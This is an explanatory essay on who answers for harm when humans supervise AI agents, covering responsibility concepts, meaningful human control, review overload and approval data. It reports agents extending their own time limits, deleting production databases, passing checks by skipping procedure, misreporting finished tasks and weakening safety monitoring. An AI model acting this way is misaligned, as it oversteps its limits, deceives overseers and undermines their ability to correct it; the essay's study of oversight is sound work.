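# Responsibility Without Control: Accountability When Humans Supervise AI Agents

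## AI agents, their supervisors and the senses of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system that plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system, without a human choosing each step. Businesses now give agents work that employees used to do, and courts, employers and professional bodies still expect a person or a company to answer when that work goes wrong. Often that person is the supervisor, someone an organisation has assigned, or simply left, to oversee the agent. The supervisor may have had little chance to understand, predict or stop what the agent did. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about how often this happens, whom it is fair to blame when it does, and whether existing law is adequate.

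The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the 1970s and compare two developers' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which large language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing the task, while Anthropic's emphasizes who chooses the steps. Who chooses the steps matters more for responsibility, because the harmful step may be one that no human chose.

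A chatbot answers a question, and a human then decides what to do with the answer. An agent acts. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, note that people have long delegated tasks to older devices such as seat belts and navigation apps. With an agent, people also delegate discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make the same distinction, between "goal autonomy", which the human keeps, and "solution autonomy", which the agent receives. The agent works out the means and revises them as information comes in. It can also enlist other AI systems and make payments directly.

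Reed and colleagues think the rules under which employers have always answered for their employees do not carry over to AI agents, even though employees also have discretion. An agent's decisions are harder to predict than an employee's because they do not follow human patterns of reasoning, and there is no reliable information afterwards about why the agent made them.

### The goal-plan-execution gap

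Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and it can make errors at either step. It may misread the request, make a wrong assumption about something the request leaves out, lose track of context partway through, or use a tool incorrectly.

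One example comes from Sakana AI, which in 2024 introduced the AI Scientist, a system for automating research. Its testers could limit how long each experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, when it should have made the experiments run faster. It pursued its goal but did not keep to the limit on how to reach it.

A less visible failure occurred in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent used only one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's mean, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance and the run passed. The team found the substitution only when it reviewed the steps. A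 supervisor who checks only the output can therefore pass work that skipped the procedure, although one case from one laboratory doesn't show how often agents do this.

### The parties, and where the human stands

Disputes over agents usually involve a developer, which builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, which uses it. The supervisor typically works for the deployer. The injured outsider is harmed but had no part in causing the harm. The European Union's AI Act also calls the business that uses a system its deployer, but Reed and colleagues reserve the word for intermediary firms that adapt a model for a particular use.

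Developers know their models' limits and common failures but not how each customer will use the models. A business knows what it wants from an agent but may not know about failures the developer has already seen.

Real incidents can involve more parties. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car-rental businesses, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login credentials and deleted a storage volume to get round the problem. Anthropic had built the model, Cursor had built the agent, and Railway, a cloud company, ran the service that accepted the delete command. PocketOS was the deployer, and its customers lost three months of reservations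 until Railway recovered the data from separate backups. The drivers who had made those reservations may never have heard of any of these companies.

The supervisor of an office agent can approve each act, watch and be able to interrupt, or be absent during the run. This three-way division comes from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command, robots that an operator oversees and can override, and robots that act with no human involvement. Military writers still speak of humans in, on and out of (or off) the loop, as DiNapoli (2026) does in *The End of the Loop*.

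A single run often mixes these positions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the human's role, from operator to observer. Just below observer is the "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential action. An approver is in the loop for a few actions and may not see the rest, and the framework leaves open how to keep the approvals meaningful. People also change position with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent let it work for extended periods instead of approving each step, yet interrupted it more often during complex tasks.

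The systems around the agent do not always change with the supervisor's position. After the deletion, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said, "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop." None of the three positions guarantees practical control, which is the ability to understand and predict what the agent does and to change it in time. A supervisor can, for example, approve an action without understanding what it will do.

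### Five senses of "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for the PocketOS deletion can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, because that was the job. The captain drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, but always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found the captain legally responsible, and the captain was also morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's distinctions to AI systems. Those distinctions, with one addition from the study of government, give five senses of responsibility.

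**Having caused something** is the widest sense of responsibility, since storms and software can be causes too. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. An outcome usually has many such causes. At PocketOS, the agent's command was one cause of the database's deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more weight on others: Railway's system required no confirmation, the access token carried broad permissions, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

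**Holding a role.** In Hart's example, two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. The friend with the maps is responsible for them from that moment, before anyone has got lost. A company can likewise make someone responsible for an AI agent, regardless of what happens later. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

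Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer to a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. Bovens counts the damage that the publicity did to her career as a consequence, apart from any penalty.

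Agents make it harder to explain what happened. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Asking the agent is a poor substitute. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent, it admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That may be true, but a false answer would have had no consequences for the agent, and Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be plausible without having any necessary connection to the truth.

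On Porter and colleagues' account, a person deserves blame only if they caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 led to a dispute over these conditions. The Decoder, citing a report in the *Financial Times*, described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption was limited to one service in one of its 39 regions.

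These two accounts can both be right about causes. Loose permissions and a drastic choice by the agent may each have been necessary, in which case calling it "user error" is mainly a way of assigning blame. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the weakness lay partly in the company's arrangements and not only in one engineer's actions. The dispute has since resumed over a later run of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting about the incidents.

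Someone is **legally liable** when a court can order them to pay compensation or impose a punishment on them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the summaries for themselves, but the court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling did not depend on finding an employee who had written the false statements.

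The five senses of responsibility often apply to different people. Someone can cause harm and owe nothing for it, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they did not contribute to, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Some separation is built in when an AI agent selects the harmful act, because the agent can be a cause of the harm but cannot deserve blame or pay damages. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that the consequences fall instead on the people and institutions around the system. Engineers can retrain or shut down a model after an accident, but the model has no job or professional standing to protect, so the prospect of a sanction does not deter it as it might deter a human operator.

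### Two forms of accountability gap

A person has formal responsibility for an outcome when a law, a contract or a job description makes that person answer for it. An accountability gap is a mismatch between formal responsibility and practical control. In such a gap, either no one has to answer for a harm, or the person who has to answer for it could not have prevented it.

New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners, among other things, that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that advice, and Farrar reports that journalists and watchdogs were unsure who was legally responsible for it. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues argue that when a low-risk system has a clear owner, the owner is responsible for it, much as a dog's owner is responsible for the dog. On that view, the answer may be clearer than it seemed, because someone can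 be responsible for harmful output that no human wrote.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the nearest human takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, a position researchers call the "moral crumple zone". Porter and colleagues add that singling out this person can hide companies and managers further up the chain who deserve as much sanction or more. A single accident can therefore leave one person with too much to answer for and several others with too little. Naming a responsible person is also not enough to close a gap, because someone without practical control is the wrong person to answer for the harm.

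### The delivery example

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a freight company tells an AI agent to reduce late deliveries for a week. The manager has 8 hours a week to supervise the agent, which takes 3,000 actions and flags 60 of them, or 2%, for approval. One of the 2,940 unflagged actions sends a refrigerated load through an unrefrigerated depot. This ruins $200,000 worth of vaccines belonging to a clinic that has no contract with the freight company.

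The causes are easy to list and include the agent's rerouting, the manager's instruction, the company's decision to give the agent control over routes, and whatever rule exempted this action from approval. The roles are also fairly clear. The manager supervises the agent, the company deploys it, and the developer answers for having built it. The manager will probably have to explain the loss to the company, which will have to explain it to the clinic. The manager can give reasons for the 60 flagged actions but can explain the rerouting only from the agent's records.

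These facts alone don't determine whether the manager deserves blame. A freight manager might be expected to foresee that pressure to cut delays could lead the agent to route cold cargo through a warm depot, and to forbid this in the instruction. But nobody asked the manager to approve this route, and the manager may not have had a real chance to catch it in 8 hours. Similar questions arise about the company, which set the hours, and about the developer, if its design determined which actions the agent flagged.

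Legal liability is even less settled. Contracts generally create duties only between the parties to them, so the clinic would have to rely on other rules, such as negligence, which provides a remedy for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The clinic could try to recover the $200,000 from the manager, the freight company or the developer, but it might fail against all three.

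## What practical control consists of

Practical control is the ability to understand and predict what an agent does and to change it in time. A supervisor can have it over some harms but not others. In the delivery example, the manager might understand the agent's cost calculations and be able to cancel any route, but would still lack practical control over the loss of the vaccines if they had no way of noticing that a refrigerated load was heading for a warm depot.

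People often use "control" to mean authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a military definition of control as the authority a commander exercises over subordinate organisations. The paper's own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Success by luck isn't reliable, so winning a lottery doesn't count as controlling it. Similarly, a manager who has the right to halt an agent, but does so at the right moment only by chance, has authority over the agent but doesn't control it.

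Causal influence is also different from control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions a person whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The push has an effect, but the person lacks the information and options to steer the process.

A stop button does not guarantee control either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for ways of intervening that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that malfunctions. On their account, a supervisor with a working button must also know that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it, want to reduce it, and have the self-control to decide on an action and follow through. Working conditions can take away that self-control. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles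 is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the supervisor's knowledge and buttons are of little use.

### Four components that depend on each other

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight of agents into four components. A supervisor who lacks any one of them gets little from the others. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's intermediate steps as well as its output. Control, which here is narrower than practical control, means directing how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

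The fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows what happens when knowledge is missing. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as either planted or swinging. The lead researcher had a quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the plotted traces don't, something has gone wrong. But this check can miss one kind of error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible. A supervisor who doesn't know about this difference could watch every step, able to pause the agent at any time, and see no reason to do so.

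Observation can fail even when the agent records everything. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log was 7,230 words long. Even a supervisor who knew the system well and held every permission would have to read a log about as long as a research paper to find a mistaken assumption.

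Suppose instead that the freight manager sees the vaccines being rerouted and understands the danger, but can stop it only by switching off the whole agent, which would halt every other shipment. A supervisor may also lack the time to act. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so even an expert with full permissions would have had almost no chance to step in.

In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided means of intervention and sometimes of control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that asking the user to click "confirm" takes less design work than showing them clearly what the agent is doing. Passi and Singh did not survey the whole market, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

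### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep it, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to develop one from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on moral responsibility. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to leave the house, so the first requirement isn't met. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and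 adapt both requirements to it.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would have to change accordingly. This is stricter than requiring the system to perform well. They describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but only by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The same test applies to the delivery agent. If it would have sent a load of canned food through the same depot, its choice did not respond to the fact that made the route dangerous.

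**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver cannot drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink.

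The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Everyone means well, but no one satisfies the condition because no one has both kinds of understanding.

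Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, which is why the commander is culpable.

### Three people who might be in control

A supervisor who can stop the agent but can't read its log may know that others will hold them to account, but can't understand what the agent is doing, and so doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. The stop button does little for tracking, because the supervisor can't base a decision to stop on reasons they can't see. Someone else, such as an engineer who reads the logs, might still give the organisation meaningful human control, but the supervisor would contribute nothing to it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a similar reaction in a drone experiment, where participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally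 connected to the crash.

A supervisor who understands the agent but is too slow to stop it has the opposite problem. This person can satisfy the tracing condition, and the system satisfies the tracking condition if the agent responds to the right reasons without help. If both conditions are met, the system is under meaningful human control even though the supervisor has no practical control during the run. An organisation therefore can't show that its supervisor could have prevented a harm just by showing that its system met both conditions.

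If the agent doesn't respond to the right reasons, the slow supervisor's responsibility depends on what happened before the run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. Pilots should check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for being unable to do it later. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who starts an agent knowing it will act too fast for them to supervise may be responsible for what follows. But if the supervisor warned the company and it ordered the run anyway, responsibility traces back to whoever gave the order.

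The hardest case is a designer who left years ago. The tracing condition allows for people in a system's design history, and a departed designer's work can still support tracking. If the designer barred refrigerated cargo from warm depots, the agent still responds to the need to keep that cargo cold. But if the company has since replaced the underlying model or connected new tools, the system the designer understood no longer exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing should ensure there are always people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, as well as someone to blame afterwards. A designer who has left can't prevent those outcomes, so the company needs a current employee who understands the system. The designer may still deserve blame for a defect they knew about and concealed.

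### Knowledge and control in the same hands

As the programmers and commanders illustrate, accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. Reed and colleagues take this general requirement from Fraser and Suzor's article *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025). Regulators have generally assumed that the firms they regulate have both the knowledge and the control.

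Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses an agent may lack the knowledge. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' products interact, in which case it may not appear until the agent is in use.

Suppose the developer of the delivery agent knows from testing that the agent tends to ignore unwritten constraints, while the freight company knows which depots lack refrigeration. The developer could change the agent but doesn't know about those depots, and the company could close them to refrigerated loads but doesn't expect the agent to send any there. Naming either one as the responsible party wouldn't give it the knowledge it lacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself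 make the company responsible for layers of the system it can't control.

No party understands the whole supply chain, so the requirement could excuse nearly everyone if taken literally. Fraser and Suzor avoid that conclusion by treating an AI hazard as a set of conditions, including the context of use and how an organisation arranges its work, instead of a single faulty output. Different parties can then take different kinds of care. The freight company didn't have to understand the model to discover that its own booking system accepted refrigerated cargo at a warm depot. Reed and colleagues would likewise keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, while holding suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

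### Objections to meaningful human control

A common complaint is that the concept is vague, because someone has to decide which reasons are relevant, whose they are, and how well the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers depend on context. They say, for instance, that a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop should. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies the concept to creative work, treats this dependence on context as an advantage over tests that check only whether a human took part.

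In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the tracking condition more specific and apply it to cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They distinguish "proximal" reasons, which are close to a single action, from "distal" ones, such as plans and values. A car can respond well to every reason to brake or give way and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the same distinction in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

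*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. According to Baum and colleagues, Veluwenkamp holds that the system must track the reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. The freight manager may have been thinking only about late deliveries, and an agent that tracked this motive perfectly would still have ruined the vaccines. Veluwenkamp's reading explains why that isn't meaningful human control, but it also means that people who disagree about ethics may disagree about who is in control.

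Control also comes in degrees, but a court or an employer often needs a yes-or-no answer. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research and describes a continuum of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a reasonable threshold for each purpose. This is workable if someone sets the threshold before the harm occurs, because people who set it afterwards may be tempted to put it just above whatever the supervisor did.

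Another objection is that companies, not individuals, control many agents. One department may set an agent's permissions while another reads its logs, and there may be no single person who understands the whole system. Chin and colleagues hold that companies can be in control, and that one party can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. On this view, the freight company might control its agent even if the manager doesn't.

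Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that an individual understand the system because, in their weapons example, the organisation collectively has the knowledge it needs but nobody puts it together. They would have institutions train people until somebody can. It may be best to use different standards for compensation and blame. A company that sets an agent's permissions can reasonably be expected to pay for the harm the agent causes, even if no employee understood the whole system, but blaming an individual requires evidence that they had control.

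### Control exercised in advance

People can also control an agent before it starts. Passi and Singh call this steering, and divide it into configuration, which limits what the agent can do, and guidance, which shapes how it works within those limits. Steering takes effort and foresight. Scientists at the biology laboratory debated how much of the method to put in their prompts. Sparse instructions leave the agent to fill the gaps, perhaps wrongly, but spelling out every detail can defeat the purpose of delegating.

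Baum and colleagues give the fullest philosophical account of this kind of control, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their main example is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines some meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but might have approved every refusal. Approving each action individually would therefore be slow and could still miss the harm.

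They propose that the leader write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which the delivery example can illustrate:

- **Purposes:** reduce late deliveries this week.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never send a refrigerated load through an unrefrigerated depot.
- **Considerations:** the condition of medical cargo matters more than punctuality.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask the manager before rerouting any medical shipment.

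After the run, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For this to work, people must be able to express the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions, compare the agent's record with it, and get revisions into the system promptly. Baum and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until technology can meet these conditions.

Baum and colleagues also argue that a supervisor who sets an agenda owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability" and distinguish it from blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for an unforeseeable harm, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had that opportunity earlier, when they could take precautions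 against harms of that type. This is a plausible basis for demanding an explanation, but it doesn't show that the person could have prevented the particular harm. It also doesn't settle who should pay, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge.

Control set up before a run can replace control during it mainly when someone has foreseen the danger and can block it physically or in software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that separate lanes could keep an automated car away from cyclists it can't handle safely. A booking system that rejects refrigerated cargo at warm depots would likewise work without anyone having to react in time. A written instruction is weaker because it works only if the agent follows it. Sakana's AI Scientist, for example, tried to extend its own time limit.

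Unforeseen dangers are harder to handle because an escalation trigger responds only to conditions that somebody thought to specify. When it does fire, the supervisor still needs the knowledge, visibility and time to make a good decision. Inspection can prevent the next loss, but it can't restore vaccines that have already spoiled. It also depends on accurate records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The researchers accept that a well-documented agenda can create an illusion of control, and they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention during the run, not a substitute.

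The account covers one person supervising one or more agents and leaves cases where several people or an institution share that role to later work. The freight manager could have written a rule about depots, but the company decided how many hours the manager had and what the agent could do without asking.

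## Why control shrinks as agents work longer and faster

When an agent works faster or for longer, its supervisor has more to check in the same number of hours. The agent may also hand parts of the job to other agents, whose work someone has to check. A company can add reviewers or review only a sample, but people can't read much faster than they already do.

### How long agents work unaided

Most uninterrupted runs are short, but the longest have grown. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed the "turns" of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the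 default in Claude Code* (2026) described newer models as practical to leave running for hours, and reported that one customer, Nuro, ran research agents overnight.

The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete by how long they would take a person. In January 2026, it estimated that the length of these tasks had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would multiply it by about 17 in a year (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours.

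An agent may finish five hours' worth of human work in much less than five hours, so METR's figures and Anthropic's measure different things. METR's may be more useful to a supervisor, because they indicate how much work there will be to check at the end.

### Review time in the delivery example

Suppose the freight manager needs 2 minutes to review one of the agent's actions properly. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 100 hours. The manager has 8 hours, which is enough for 240 actions, or 8% of them. To look at all of them in that time, the manager would have to spend less than 10 seconds on each.

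The manager reviews the 60 flagged actions first, which takes 2 hours. The remaining 6 hours are enough for 180 of the 2,940 unflagged actions, or about 6%. If the manager picks these at random, the chance that they include the rerouting of the vaccines is also about 6%. Even then, the manager would have to recognise the danger before the truck reached the depot. Searching the list for refrigerated loads would work much better, but only if the manager already suspected that refrigerated loads were the problem.

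A hundred hours of review a week is two and a half full-time jobs. The company could hire people to do it, so the manager lacks control partly because of the company's budget. But if the agent's workload doubled, full review would take five employees, and the manager's 8 hours would cover 4% of the actions. At some point it would be cheaper to have people plan the routes themselves.

### Understanding, prediction and intervention

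Long tasks are hard to understand because later steps depend on earlier ones. To judge an agent's 500th action, a supervisor may need to know what the agent assumed at the 20th. Passi and Singh observe that users often can't tell from the records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed strategy. Fast agents also add to the record faster than anyone can read it.

Using several agents makes the work even harder to follow, because one agent's output becomes another's input. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several professions, describes how errors can spread and grow this way until people struggle to trace them. Asking the agents to explain more doesn't necessarily help. The paper cites research in which detailed explanations overloaded people, who then relied on the system more.

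Long runs are harder to predict because agents revise their plans when they meet errors or new information. Small uncertainties also add up. Suppose a supervisor has a 99.9% chance of expecting each action, independently of the others. The chance of a run with no surprises is then about 90% for 100 actions and 5% for 3,000. Real actions aren't independent and most surprises are harmless, but the calculation illustrates how a supervisor who can predict almost every action may still fail to predict the whole run.

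A supervisor who checks an agent after every ten actions can notice a change of plan and adjust their expectations. A fast agent may take a thousand actions between checks. When several agents work together, testing each one separately isn't enough to predict what the group will do. Passi and Singh note that failures can also come from communication between agents, for example when one doesn't ask for information it needs.

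To intervene, a supervisor needs enough time between noticing a problem and the harm it causes. During a long run, hundreds of later actions may build on an early mistake before anyone sees it, and the supervisor then has to undo those as well. A fast agent can leave no time to intervene, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. If several agents are involved, the others still have whatever the agent that made the mistake passed to them before it was stopped.

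Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models and found that people were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring more of the complex tasks. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see any review that happened later in a customer's business.

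Supervisors also rely on monitoring that works, but ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found cases of its agents weakening the company's safety monitoring.

### Approval without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that people can keep approving work long after they have stopped understanding it. The paper considers software companies where agents write code, automated checks test it, and a human reviewer approves each change before it takes effect. At low volumes, the reviewer reads the code. As the volume grows, the company keeps the approval step, but the reviewer no longer has time to read everything.

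By their definition, a "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity for it. Someone has authority if they hold the formal right to make the decision and the organisation recognises them as the person who made it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does, what it is based on and how it could fail, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. It depends on time, attention and access to the underlying material, so even an expert may lack it if they have a long queue of decisions to review. The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes would have serious consequences.

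Romanchuk and Bondar compare two rates. G is the number of decisions requiring approval in a given period, and H is the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that period. If G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand every decision. As G rises above H, the time for each decision shrinks. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the reviewer has too little time to understand a decision and instead approves it based on a substitute for understanding, such as a report that all automated tests have passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". The company records the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the decision.

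The argument depends on five conditions:

- Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can verify them.
- Each decision needs a formal human sign-off.
- Nobody has the job of answering for decisions in batches.
- The organisation favours speed over depth of review.
- The organisation assigns authority decision by decision, not for the system as a whole.

On this account, better tools or training can raise the volume at which review breaks down, but they can't remove the limit while the conditions hold.

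In the delivery example, H is 240 actions a week. If the manager had to approve all 3,000 actions, G would be 12.5 times H, and most approvals would probably be rituals. But the agent asks for approval of only 60, so the manager can review each one properly. The vaccines are still lost, because their route is among the 2,940 actions that nobody has to approve. A company can avoid ritual review by requiring fewer approvals, but it then depends on the agent, or whoever wrote its rules, to pick the actions that need review.

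Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automated checks can make the problem worse. The checks confirm, for example, that the code builds and existing tests pass, but not that the tests are adequate or that the change does what anyone intended. Each new check gives reviewers another quick signal to rely on, but no extra time. Under pressure, they shift their attention from the code to the signals. Eventually they lose the habit of reading the code, and H itself falls.

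Suppose the freight company added automatic checks on drivers' hours, delivery addresses and cost. The vaccine route might pass all three, even though none of them covered temperature. A busy manager who saw three green ticks might then be more inclined to approve the route than if there had been no checks.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue for these claims but do not measure them. Their code examples are schematic, they give no value for τ, and they state that their conclusion follows from their assumptions and has not been validated empirically. The basic limit does follow, because people who can understand only so many decisions but have to approve many more will approve some that they don't understand. Determining whether review collapses suddenly at a threshold or declines gradually would require data.

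The claim about automated checks is also weaker. A reviewer who no longer has to run tests by hand could use the time to read the code more closely. Romanchuk and Bondar largely rule this out by assuming that the organisation prefers speed. That assumption is plausible for many companies, but a company could decide otherwise.

### What people do when agents ask for approval

Much of the available data on approval comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. In August 2026 it stopped making manual approval the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code. The new default, "auto mode", uses an automated classifier to block risky actions and let the rest proceed.

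Anthropic reported that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. It took this as a sign that many were clicking without reading, although most of the commands were probably safe to approve. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the system not to ask again about a type of command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off, which is more direct evidence that people were avoiding the requests.

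Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

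The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. Still, they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If people behaved the same way alongside the classifier, requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

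These results complicate the case against automated checks. Adding automation may prevent more harm even if it leaves a supervisor with less understanding, because the human approval it replaces was catching so little. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is about whether anyone can take responsibility for a decision, not how many accidents happen.

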